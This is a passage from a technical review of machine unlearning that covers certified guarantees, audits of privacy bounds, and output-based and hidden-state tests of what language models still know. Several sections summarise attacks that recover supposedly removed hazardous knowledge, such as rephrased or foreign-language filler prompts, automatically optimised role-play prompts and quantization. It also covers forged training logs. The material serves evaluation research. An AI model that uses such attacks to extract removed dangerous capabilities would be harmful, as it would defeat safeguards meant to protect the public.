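A model can meet this standard and still be useless. Pandey and colleagues note that a method outputting pure noise is perfectly private, so anyone who proves a certificate also has to show that the model still works.

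### How noise buys the guarantee

An updated model can be very close to the reference model and still be easy to tell apart from it. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear regression in which one coefficient depends on a single record. Without that record in the training data, the coefficient is exactly zero. An update that leaves it at 0.0001 has removed almost all of the record's effect, but anyone who sees a non-zero value knows that the record was there. If both models contain random noise with a spread of, say, 0.01, a difference of 0.0001 is almost impossible to detect.

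For linear classifiers such as logistic regression, the method of Guo and colleagues has four steps.

1. During the original training, the developer adds a random linear term $b^{\top}w$ to the loss, which tilts it slightly.
2. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the developer moves the trained weights $w^*$ to $w^-=w^*+H^{-1}\Delta$. Here $\Delta$ is the deleted record's contribution to the gradient, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. This is one step of Newton's method towards the new minimum.
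3. The developer bounds the gradient $u$ left over at $w^-$, which would be zero at the exact minimum. In logistic regression with $n$ records of length at most 1 and regularisation strength $\lambda$, the length of $u$ is at most $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$.
4. The guarantee follows if the spread of $b$, which the developer had to choose before training, is large enough compared with that bound.

The last step works because weights that leave a gradient $u$ under the tilt $b$ have zero gradient under the tilt $b-u$. Exact retraining would therefore have produced the same weights if the random tilt had been $b-u$. If the two tilts are almost equally likely, the weights are almost equally likely to have come from unlearning or retraining. The Newton step certifies nothing without the noise, as *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) also notes.

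The proof requires a convex loss with a single minimum, because otherwise several models could minimize the loss on the remaining data. It also requires a developer who knows exactly how the model was trained and who added the noise during training. The leftover gradients add up over successive deletions, so the developer eventually has to retrain.

The amount of noise needed for the guarantee depends on which curve the developer has to stay above. Pandey and colleagues replace the two straight lines of the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition with the Gaussian curve $G_\mu$, and call the result Gaussian certifiability. The bound must hold in both directions, with high probability over the training data. They prefer this definition because modern models have a large number of weights.

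Suppose an update leaves the weights a distance $r$ from the retrained weights. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $r/\mu$ to each of the $p$ weights gives exactly the curve $G_\mu$, whatever $p$ is, because only the noise along the line between the two models affects the test. The full noise vector is about $\sqrt{p}\,r/\mu$ long. Gaussian noise cannot give a guarantee with $\delta=0$, and the usual substitute is a noise vector $b$ with density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon\|b\|/r}$ and typical length $p\,r/\varepsilon$. With 10,000 weights and $\mu=\varepsilon=1$, the Gaussian noise is about 100 times as long as $r$, and the substitute is about 10,000 times as long. The two guarantees are still similar in strength, since when the two models are equally likely, the best test is right 69% of the time under the Gaussian guarantee and at most 73% under the other.

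This explains a disagreement over how many Newton steps a developer needs. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), which does not use the Gaussian curve, finds that one step requires so much noise that it damages parts of the model that should stay intact, and that two steps require far less. Pandey and colleagues prove that one step is enough with Gaussian noise. In their simulations, with as many weights as records and between 500 and 5,000 of each, the gap in test loss between the unlearned and the retrained model shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{p}$. With the substitute noise it did not shrink at all. Their proof still assumes a convex loss, and the number of deleted records must grow more slowly than the fourth root of the size of the dataset. (The fourth root of a million is about 32.)

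Neural networks do not have convex losses. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, get round this by clipping. The developer shrinks the trained weights, if necessary, to a length of at most $C_0$, then fine-tunes on the retain set for $T$ steps, limiting each gradient to length $C_1$ and adding Gaussian noise at every step. Clipping limits how far apart two runs can be, one starting from the trained model and the other from a model that never saw the forget set, and the noise hides what difference remains. With learning rate $\gamma$, a noise variance of

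$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2T}\,(C_0+C_1\gamma T)^2$$

per step is enough, whatever the loss function. The reference here is the same noisy procedure applied to a model trained without the forget set, so both sides of the comparison contain the noise.

### An audit by guessing

A proof covers only the procedure it describes, and a developer may violate one of its assumptions without noticing. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, July 2026) presents an audit that can catch this by turning correct guesses about the forget set into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

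The auditor knows the training and unlearning algorithms, the initial weights and the order of the training data, and can rerun the whole process. The auditor doesn't know the other random choices made in the audited run, and sees only the unlearned model, not the one from before unlearning.

The experimenters set aside about a tenth of the training data and split it into batches. In each run, they pick half of the batches at random, train the model on these and the retain set, and then unlearn the selected batches. They leave the other batches out of both steps. The auditor guesses which batches the model learned and unlearned, abstaining when unsure, and scores a point for each correct guess. If unlearning were perfect, the auditor would get half of its guesses right on average.

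Random assignment matters because some examples look like training data even when the model was never trained on them. In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) use a similar symmetry, in which every example is sometimes forgotten and sometimes unseen. They prove that every attacker then has an advantage of exactly zero against a retrained model. Ordinary scores based on guessing whether an example was in the training data don't guarantee this, and can rank an approximate unlearning method above retraining.

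The step from guesses to $\varepsilon$ goes through *local differential privacy*, which limits how much a procedure's output can depend on a secret. If the unlearning satisfies the definition with $\delta=0$, then whichever half of the batches the experimenters picked, the probabilities for the unlearned model are within a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ of those for one fixed reference, trained on the retain set alone. Any two choices therefore give probabilities within a factor $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of each other. The auditor's guess depends on the choice only through the model, so the guess is locally differentially private with parameter $2\varepsilon$. With $M$ equally likely choices, the auditor's chance of naming the right one is at most

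$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+M-1}.$$

There are 20 ways to pick three of six batches, so a blind guess is right 5% of the time. If $\varepsilon=1$, an auditor can be right at most 28% of the time, so one who reliably does better has shown that $\varepsilon$ is above 1. Sarmasarkar and colleagues extend this to partly correct guesses and report bounds at 95% confidence.

They ran the audit on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on a small network that predicts Shakespeare's text letter by letter. The classifier had to forget 4,500 images, and the text model 33 of 300 roles. In one version of the image task the forgotten images were a random sample, and in another they came largely from classes that the retain set lacked. These are the lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ for three methods with no valid guarantee on these networks:

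| Method | Random images | Separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Newton-type update with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

The 142.5 came from a method whose inventors proved a certificate for convex losses. The classifier's loss is not convex, so the proof does not apply, and the audit exposed that gap. Two methods with valid certificates, tested only on the images, gave very small bounds. For the clipping approach of Koloskova and colleagues, the bound was about zero at every setting.

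Those settings included a target of $\varepsilon=100{,}000$, at which a certificate provides no guarantee. The method may forget far better than anyone has proved, or the auditor may have been weak, and the result can't distinguish between the two. The auditor could be at fault because its guesses relied on the model's output probabilities, while the guarantee concerns the weights. This part of the audit also used only six batches and 100 runs, so by the formula of Sarmasarkar and colleagues, even an auditor who was right every time could have reported an $\varepsilon$ of only about 3.2. When they moved to simple convex problems and let the auditor read the weights, the measured bounds came much closer to the certified values.

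An audit can therefore refute a claimed $\varepsilon$ but cannot prove one. A lower bound of zero holds for every unlearning method, including the worst. Gradient ascent on Shakespeare also came close to zero, even though the method has no proof behind it.

### The same guarantee, measured by stronger testers

People who audit differential privacy faced this problem earlier. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) studied models whose training clips gradients and adds noise so that no single record has much influence. The theory gives an upper bound on the privacy loss $\varepsilon$, and an attack gives a lower bound. The researchers tested six increasingly strong kinds of adversary against the same training method.

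The weakest adversary could only query the finished model, and had to say whether one ordinary image had been in its training data. Against an image classifier with a proved $\varepsilon$ of 4, this adversary flagged 1.7% of the images that had been in the data and 0.2% of those that had not, for a measured $\varepsilon$ of 0.31. If 0.31 were the true value, a tester who accepts 5% false alarms would catch at most 7% of the images that had been in the data, whereas the proved value allows up to 98%.

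The measured $\varepsilon$ rose when the adversary could design the image in question. In the experiments on handwritten digits, where the proved $\varepsilon$ was 2, the measured value reached 2 once the adversary could also see every intermediate model, tamper with the gradients and choose the whole dataset. So the theory was right about the worst case, and the first attack had been too weak to show it. However, seeing all the intermediate models was hardly better than seeing only the last one. Much of the rise came from control over the training process, which someone who downloads a language model does not have. For a developer facing only that kind of attacker, the low figure may be more accurate.

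Triantafillou and colleagues applied the same lesson to unlearning when they scored a competition with more than 1,100 teams. They tried many attacks on each forgotten example and kept the highest estimate of $\varepsilon$, because a weak attack can fail even when the unlearning is poor.

### Distinguishable but no more capable

Indistinguishability may be the wrong requirement, as well as a hard one to check. Suppose the developer of the toy model empties the table of forbidden facts but leaves the gate shut. In a model that never learned the facts, the gate would be open. Anyone with the weights can tell the two models apart with certainty, so the unlearning fails the definition for every $\varepsilon$, even though no forbidden facts are left to recover.

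In the audit, $\varepsilon$ followed ability only loosely. For gradient ascent and plain fine-tuning, the bounds on $\varepsilon$ were around 80 in both versions of the image task. But the models classified 59% of the forgotten images correctly when these were a random sample, and about 3% when they came from separate classes. The same models classified about 54% of entirely new images correctly, so the 59% is mostly not a failure of unlearning. They had learned the classes from the retained images, as a reference model would.

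The problem is worse if the reference model has a dangerous ability, because the inequality $Q(E)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(E)+\delta$ then requires the unlearned model to have it too. If an attack succeeds on 60% of reference models, a certificate with $\varepsilon=0.1$ guarantees that it succeeds on at least 54% of the unlearned ones. A developer who made the unlearned models safer by reducing that rate to 10% would lose the certificate.

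A one-sided standard avoids penalising that developer. It asks only that the unlearned model offer no more help than the reference model on the tasks that matter. Let $s_a(W)$ be the score, from 0 to 1, that an attack $a$ reaches on those tasks when it starts from the weights $W$. The requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P}[s_a(W)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}[s_a(W)]+\eta$$

for every attack $a$ in the adversary class, with a small allowance $\eta$. Full indistinguishability implies this: a certificate with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$ gives $\eta=0.05$ for every possible attack and task. The converse fails, because the emptied table behind a shut gate passes the one-sided test with $\eta=0$. A full table behind a shut gate still fails, provided that the class includes fine-tuning.

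Hsu and colleagues measure something close to this in image classifiers, which they call *residual knowledge*. The unlearned model still recognises a slightly altered forget-set image that a retrained model gets wrong. With tiny alterations, more than 7% of the forgotten images in CIFAR-10 showed it. They also argue that altered images can separate two models even when the unlearning has a certificate. But that result concerns particular pairs of models, and two reference models trained from different random seeds would also disagree on some images, so the guarantee about distributions still holds.

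The one-sided standard has its own drawbacks. Someone has to list the tasks that matter, and any task missing from the list is unprotected. The standard also doesn't settle which reference model to use. If the reference model can do the dangerous thing, the unlearned model can do it too and still pass, so the developer needs either a reference trained without anything that teaches the ability or an absolute limit on the score.

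For personal data, the two-sided standard is better. If a model was trained on the records of a psychiatric clinic, discovering that someone's record was among them harms that person, even if the model can't repeat any of it. With a dangerous ability, the harm comes from what people can do with the model, so a harmless trace that the model once had it does not matter. Guo and colleagues called certified removal "a very strong notion" and expected that weaker ones would often be enough.

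### How far this is from language models

According to the January 2026 survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, no method gives practical guarantees at the scale of large language models. Two other 2026 papers prove guarantees for much simpler models. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) extends Gaussian certifiability to a series of released models, which matters because someone can compare the versions. The levels combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so four releases at $\mu=0.5$ amount to $\mu=1$. The models are regularised regressions, and the real data are credit-default records. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) tests logistic regression on handwritten characters. It also assumes that the developer withdraws each old version when publishing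 a new one, which is impossible once other people have downloaded the weights.

The clipping approach applies to neural networks of any size, but the noise becomes enormous for large ones. At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the formula given earlier adds noise to every weight with a total standard deviation of at least ten times $C_0$, the limit on the length of the entire weight vector. For a model with seven billion weights, the noise would be more than 800,000 times as long as the weight vector itself. Koloskova and colleagues use a sharper formula in practice, but it still adds noise to every weight separately. Further fine-tuning on the retain set, without noise, does not weaken the guarantee, but after so much noise it would amount to training the model again. The guarantee also covers only particular training examples, and Koloskova and colleagues treat topics as a separate problem.

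The methods developers use on language models, such as gradient ascent and NPO, work mainly from the forget set. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) show why methods that use only the forget set cannot guarantee in general that the result will match a retrained model. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in different orders, then had each model unlearn the same dataset, a set of refusals to unsafe requests. In a Llama model with eight billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when that dataset had come first in fine-tuning and by 2.9 when it had come last. For linear regression, they prove that the gap between two models trained in different orders grows exponentially during unlearning, so at most one of them can stay close to the retrained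 model. These results do not cover methods that also use the retain set.

Even an audit is infeasible at this scale. Auditing one setting of the clipping method took 1,100 complete runs of training and unlearning: 50 calibration runs for each of the 20 possible choices of batches, then one run for each of the audit's 100 rounds. An outsider who receives only the finished weights cannot run such an audit and has to trust that the developer ran the certified procedure, since a developer can forge training records.

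## The case for testing what the model says

A developer can estimate how often a language model reveals a forbidden fact by asking it a few hundred questions and reading the answers, while auditing a certificate takes many complete runs of training and unlearning. Defenders of output tests also say that outputs are the right thing to test, because a model does harm through what it writes. Most users reach the model through a chat window or a programming interface and never work with the weights directly, so they can't misuse a trace of the capability that never affects the text.

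Stronger standards may also be unattainable. Yu and colleagues showed that methods using only the forget set cannot in general match a retrained model. They also found that the damage unlearning did to a model's score on school mathematics differed by over 20% depending on the order of its earlier training. They call for a new definition of unlearning for cases where nobody can inspect the training history.

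Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, define success entirely by outputs. Let $h(x,y)$, between 0 and 1, measure how clearly the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ shows the unwanted material. The risk is

$$R=\sup_{\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\big[h(x,y)\big],$$

where each $\Pi$ is a distribution of prompts, such as the plain questions, their paraphrases or their translations. The developer declares these ways of asking in advance, and the unlearning succeeds if even the worst of them keeps $R$ below a limit. Having weights like a retrained model's is, for Feng and colleagues, "neither necessary nor sufficient".

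### A limit on bad outputs

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (October 2026) argue most directly against indistinguishability in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. They ask which model a person should prefer: one that never trained on her data but may still reveal private facts about her, or one that trained on her data but is guaranteed not to reveal those facts. They prefer the model with the guarantee.

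Their definition starts with a function that grades each output against the truth. An output is *admissible* if its grade reaches a threshold. For two numbers $0\le\alpha\le\beta\le1$, the unlearning succeeds if

$$\Pr_{\text{retain}}(\text{admissible})\ge1-\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad\Pr_{\text{forget}}(\text{not admissible})\ge\beta.$$

If "admissible" means "correct", with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.7$, the model has to get at least 90% of the retained questions right and at least 70% of the forgotten ones wrong. The conditions don't involve a reference model, and the developer may meet them by any means, including filtering the finished text.

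As written, the definition works for knowledge but not for toxicity, although Alkhatib and colleagues intend it for both. If "admissible" means "not toxic", the second condition requires toxic answers on the forget set, and if it means "toxic", the first condition requires them on the retain set. Using a separate grader for each condition would fix this.

A tester can use a finite sample to check a claim about what the model says. Suppose the developer promises that the model leaks private information in at most 1% of its answers, one of the targets Alkhatib and colleagues suggest. If the true rate were higher, the chance that 299 random prompts would produce no leaks would be less than 5%. So 299 answers without a leak support the promise at 95% confidence.

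The guarantee covers only prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts, with one answer to each. Attackers choose their own prompts and can repeat them. At a leak rate of 1%, 128 independent answers include at least one leak 72% of the time. Alkhatib and colleagues accept that the guarantee can fail when people deliberately probe the forget set, and they point to statistical methods for handling prompts that shift after testing. They also call for separate research on stopping adversaries from reconstructing training data from the weights, and describe the two lines of work as "necessary and complementary", so they do not offer output control as a defence against someone who has the weights.

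### Forged records and facts from elsewhere

Alkhatib and colleagues have three objections to using a retrained model as the standard. One is that similar weights do not guarantee similar behaviour. When they flipped the signs of randomly chosen weights in the first layer of an image classifier, the whole weight vector moved by less than 2% of its length, but accuracy fell by 82 percentage points. This is a problem for methods that only bring the weights close to a retrained model's, but not for an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ certificate, which covers behaviour too.

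The objection about forgery comes from *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021). A developer might offer the training log as proof that a model never used a certain record. The log lists the data used in each step and the weights after it, so a verifier can recompute the steps and check that the weights match. But the data affect a step only through the average gradient over a small batch, and a different batch can have nearly the same average. A dishonest developer can therefore search the remaining data for batches to replace those that contained the record, then present the old model, unchanged, as one that never saw it. Thudi and colleagues prove that a forger with unlimited data and a free choice of batch size can keep the error in the recomputed weights below any tolerance.

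In practice, verifiers can catch the forgeries made so far. Even a genuine log doesn't reproduce exactly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this harmless error for several kinds of network and found that existing forgeries often left errors several orders of magnitude larger.

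Better forgeries may be hard to find. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that, under mild conditions, the volume of data points whose gradient lies within $\epsilon$ of a target shrinks like $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d-r=20$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this factor is $10^{-20}$. A forger who searches deliberately might still find such points, but Dixit and colleagues expect the resulting data to look unnatural enough for a statistical test to flag. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that the developer carried out the unlearning, with defences against two known forging attacks.

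Forging also leaves the definition of indistinguishability intact. The definition compares how often two procedures produce given weights, and a hand-picked sequence of batches is no evidence of how often honest training would produce them. Forging defeats only one way of proving which procedure the developer ran. Thudi and colleagues concluded that developers should use algorithms that outsiders can audit, and did not propose output tests as the remedy. Alkhatib and colleagues are right that a claim about outputs needs no training log, since anyone with suitable questions can check it. But a developer who knows the questions can build a model to pass the test.

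Their remaining objection is that a model can infer forgotten content from other sources. Alkhatib and colleagues got recognisable pictures of SpongeBob from CommonCanvas-XL-C, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons photographs. Making an unlearned model match one like that would not protect the character's owner. Their example with a language model is weaker. They questioned a version of Llama 2 from which other researchers had tried to unlearn the Harry Potter books, and it answered a question about a sport played on broomsticks with "Quaffle", a word from the books. That model had been trained on the books, so incomplete unlearning would explain the answer equally well.

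Defenders of indistinguishability can reply that the problem is the choice of reference model, and that a test for removing an ability needs a reference trained without anything that teaches that ability. This works in principle, but for a large model it may be impossible to find everything that has to be left out. In that case, an absolute limit on harmful outputs is a more useful guarantee. However, the limit need not apply only to the model as released, and a tester can check it again after fine-tuning.

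### Direct questions and logits

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) divides measures of what a model remembers into those based on its final text, those based on its logits, and attacks used to guess whether a text was in the training data. The simplest way to test the final text is to ask the model each question once, in plain words, and count the right answers.

Even among tests of what the model says, the format matters. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied twelve unlearning methods to the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on WMDP. On multiple choice, the versions unlearned with NPO and RMU scored almost the same, 28% and 27%. When the models answered in free text and another model judged whether each answer implied the right one, the original model passed on 70% of the questions,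 the RMU version on 16% and the NPO version on 2%. A version unlearned with ELM, which trains a model to answer dangerous questions as a novice would, passed on 38%.

The NPO model's free-text answers had largely broken down, and it did much worse than the RMU model on free-text tests of harmless abilities. Its 2% score therefore doesn't mean that NPO removed the knowledge more cleanly, because counting only right answers doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from an inability to write sentences.

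A tester with access to the logits can check whether a model still ranks the right option highest, even when it refuses, rambles or answers in the wrong format. The logits can also show how an unlearning method works. In one comparison by Fan and colleagues, NPO pushed the logits of all four options down to similar low values, while RMU kept them closer to their original values but changed their order.

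In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) checked whether answer format was hiding much knowledge. They tested eight unlearning methods across three families of open models, including Zephyr-7B, on the biology questions of WMDP. They scored each question twice, once by the token the model produced and once by the highest logit among A, B, C and D. If the model produced any other token, they gave it 25%, the score for guessing.

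The original Zephyr-7B scored 66.5%. The RMU and ELM versions both scored about 30%, but for different reasons. Only 40% of the RMU version's answers were in the right format, and about 40% of those were correct. Counting the other 60% as 25% correct gives $0.4\times0.4+0.6\times0.25=0.31$. The ELM version used the right format 90% of the time but was wrong more often.

The output and logit scores correlated strongly across methods, and Jang and colleagues conclude that the format of the models' answers was not hiding knowledge. Part of that agreement is automatic, because the two scores must match on any question where the model outputs its highest-ranked token and that token is one of the four letters. For ELM, this happens on nine questions in ten. The scores can differ only when an answer is in the wrong format, so the finding is most informative about methods like RMU, which produce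 many such answers.

### Many answers to one question

Without the logits, a tester can look for unlikely answers by asking the same question repeatedly. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, score the most revealing of $k$ sampled answers,

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\big],$$

where $S_j$ is the leakage score of answer $j$. They draw 200 answers to each question and average over every way of choosing $k$ of them. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, and $c$ of the $n$ answers leak, the estimate for that question is

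$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With two leaks in 200 answers, this gives 1% for a single answer and 87% for 128 answers.

Reisizadeh and colleagues applied the measure to one-billion-parameter models that had learned about TOFU's fictional authors. They sampled answers from the models' full output distributions and used another model to judge whether each answer implied the correct one.

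| Model | Leak in 1 answer | Leak in 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| After NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Reference model | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| After RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Even the reference model, which never saw the forgotten authors, scores higher with more samples, rising from 0.169 to 0.622. Some of the facts are easy to guess, and a model gets many of those right at least once in 128 tries. Guessing could therefore explain part of the rise that Reisizadeh and colleagues take as evidence that unlearned models do not forget. The evidence against NPO is how far it scores above the reference model, a gap that grows from 0.04 to 0.12. Multiple-choice questions need the same correction, because a model that guesses among four options has a 90% chance of picking the right one at least once in eight tries.

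Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, a method that repeatedly samples answers during unlearning, finds those that leak, and adds them to the forget set. Its result is far below the reference model's, too low for a model that has merely lost the facts. A model that never knew an author's birthplace would sometimes guess it correctly. A model that names every plausible city except the right one still has information about the answer, which a patient tester could use.

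Sampling settings can hide a leak. Many interfaces restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that with this share set to 20%, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant no matter how many answers they drew, even at a high temperature, which makes sampling more random. A result from a restricted interface therefore may not hold for someone who can change the settings.

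### Rephrased and optimised prompts

More samples do not help if the wording of the question triggers the suppression. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Jang and colleagues therefore tested rephrasings, many adapted from Doshi and Stickland (2024). They turned questions into conversations or poems, translated them, removed technical terms, and put unrelated filler text in front. One kind of filler, in another language, raised the accuracy of the ELM version of Zephyr-7B to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. That restored more than three-quarters of the original's lead over guessing. The filler contained no biology, so the knowledge must have been in the model.

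No other method showed a comparable recovery. Models treated with RMU and two other methods resisted the rephrasings and kept their general abilities. Models treated with four more methods also resisted, but they had lost some general ability, which may partly explain their resistance.

An attacker can also use a program to improve the prompts. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues did this with a three-billion-weight Llama model that they had trained on every author in TOFU. They unlearned two of the authors with each of four methods: NPO, its variants SimNPO and AltPO, and RMU. A second model then wrote prompts in eight styles, such as role play and appeals to authority, and revised the ones that failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. They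 tested each method with 320 attacks, one in each style for each of 40 questions.

| Method | Forget quality | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| Unprotected base model | – | 87.5% |

Forget quality is TOFU's p-value from comparing the unlearned model with a reference model on ordinary questions. Three of the methods scored above 0.91, close to the maximum of 1, yet attacks on them still succeeded 72.8% to 75.3% of the time. Attacks succeeded most often against RMU, at 84.3%, which had a lower forget quality.

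Some of the recovered answers are convincing. The NPO version reproduced, almost word for word, a long sentence about how an invented author's parents had influenced his style, which nobody could guess. But the overall rates are probably too high. Gupta and colleagues report no attack rate for a model that never saw the two authors, and such a model would get some answers right by luck, such as an author's gender. Their scoring model's judgments also matched a human's on only seven of ten answers. An answer that got both parents' occupations wrong scored 0.74. Two answers from the RMU version described a novelist as an expert on programming and scored 0.189 and 0.213, one on each side of the threshold. If entirely wrong answers often score about 0.2, many of the successes may be false.

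When Gupta and colleagues translated the plain questions into seven other languages, only 2.95% of the answers counted as leaks. But they scored the answers by word overlap with the answer key, which would miss a correct answer in Arabic or Japanese if the key was in English.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) uses WMDP's multiple-choice questions, which need no judge. It reports each method's accuracy on direct questions and its highest accuracy under a range of attacks, including worked examples placed before the question and automatically optimised prompts. On the biology questions, an eight-billion-weight Llama model scored 69% before unlearning. On direct questions, it scored almost the same after SimNPO (26%) as after RMU (25%), but under the best attack it scored 60% after SimNPO and 28% after RMU.

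Diamant and colleagues also wrote 100 harmless questions on closely related biology, and the Llama model's score on these fell from 100% to 26% after RMU. RMU's resistance may therefore have come from destroying most of what the model knew about the area. They dropped one prompt optimiser because its prompts often contained clues to the answers, a problem that *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) also raises.

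### Models that other people can change

Logits make rare answers much easier to find. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a particular answer, a tester with the logits can calculate that chance by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. A tester with only text would need about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. A tester can also use logits to distinguish refusal from ignorance, because a model that refuses may still rank the right option first. Logits help less with a fact that the model could express in thousands of ways, since the tester would have to add up the chances of all of them. If unlearning has levelled the logits, the tester learns no more from them than from the text, even if the hidden states still contain the answer.

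If a developer keeps a model's weights private and offers access only through an interface, it may not matter whether a capability was removed or only hidden. Users can get only what the model outputs, and a broad enough set of output tests measures that. But if the developer releases the weights, people can fine-tune, edit or compress the model, and the altered versions may produce outputs that the released version would not.

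Unlearned knowledge can also return without an attack. Fan and colleagues stored unlearned models with fewer bits per weight, as people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware. One model had unlearned the Harry Potter books with NPO. Its score on questions about the books was 2.1 at both full precision and eight bits per weight, but rose to 30.3 at four bits. On WMDP, the same four-bit compression left an NPO model's score at 28%. Both models seemed to have forgotten at full precision, and a tester could not have predicted from those scores which one would recover.

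## The case for probing hidden states

A language model computes an answer over many layers, but its text shows only the final result. The argument for probing is that if a tester can read a fact from the hidden states at any layer, the model still contains that fact, regardless of its output. Anyone with the weights could extract the fact the same way, by discarding the later layers and training a new output stage to replace them.

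In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a follow-up to their work on leak@k, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked a seven-billion-parameter Llama model what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a fact from MUSE's news articles. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but a probe on one of its later layers gave the correct year, 2005. Models unlearned in two other ways also answered incorrectly, and probes on them also gave 2005.

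### What the output layer can ignore

The decoder, the last stage of a language model, multiplies the final hidden state $R$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector, which gives one logit for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the hidden state can move along a direction $v$ without affecting the output if all the entries of $Wv$ are equal. Reisizadeh and colleagues call a direction $v$ of length 1 *ε-insensitive* if every entry of $Wv$ is within $\varepsilon$ of some common number.

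Let $S$ be the secret, such as the right answer to a question. Suppose that the hidden state's position along $v$ is $\mu_S$, which depends on the secret, plus normally distributed noise with variance $\tau^2$. Let $Z$ be the next token, and $C$ the prompt together with the answer so far. The theorem gives two bounds on information:

$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S),\qquad I(S;R)\ge\tfrac12\log\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big).$$

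Here $N$ is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance when $\mu_S$ is normally distributed. The decoder affects the bound on the output, through $\varepsilon$, but not the bound on the hidden state. Training that only lowers $\varepsilon$ can therefore keep the secret out of the output while leaving it in the hidden state.

In the proof of the output bound, changing the secret from $s$ to $s'$ moves each logit by at most $\varepsilon|\mu_s-\mu_{s'}|$, apart from a constant shared by all logits. If two sets of logits differ by at most $\eta$, their softmax distributions have a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) of at most $\eta^2/2$. Averaged over two independent secrets, $(\mu_s-\mu_{s'})^2$ is twice the variance of $\mu_S$, which gives the bound.

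The toy model's late gate works this way if we treat the gate as part of the decoder. Suppose each question has two options and the hidden state before the gate is at $+1$ along $v$ when the first option is right and at $-1$ when the second is. The right option's logit is $5g$ higher than the other's, so $\varepsilon=2.5g$. At $g=0.01$, an answer reveals at most 0.0009 bits about which option is right, while the hidden state holds the full bit. With the gate shut, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the answer reveals nothing.

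The theorem has two problems as stated. A model's hidden state is a fixed function of $C$, so once $C$ is known, the next token gives no further information about the secret. The conditional information in the output bound is therefore zero for every model, including one that answers every question correctly. The proof also assumes noise that is independent of $C$, which a fixed function of $C$ cannot contain. Both problems disappear if the noise represents differences between prompts and needs to be independent only of the secret. The same proof then gives $I(S;Z)\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$, without conditioning on $C$.

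The lower bound gives no guarantee when the secret has finitely many possible values, because $N(\mu_S)$ is then zero. This includes multiple-choice questions, even those where the hidden state clearly holds the answer, as in the toy example.

The theorem shows that a model's hidden state can hold information that its output doesn't reveal, but not that unlearning produces such models. A real decoder has tens of thousands of rows and only a few thousand columns, so it will usually have no direction for which $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no measurements of $\varepsilon$, and their evidence about real models comes from probes.

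### Probes that write out the answer

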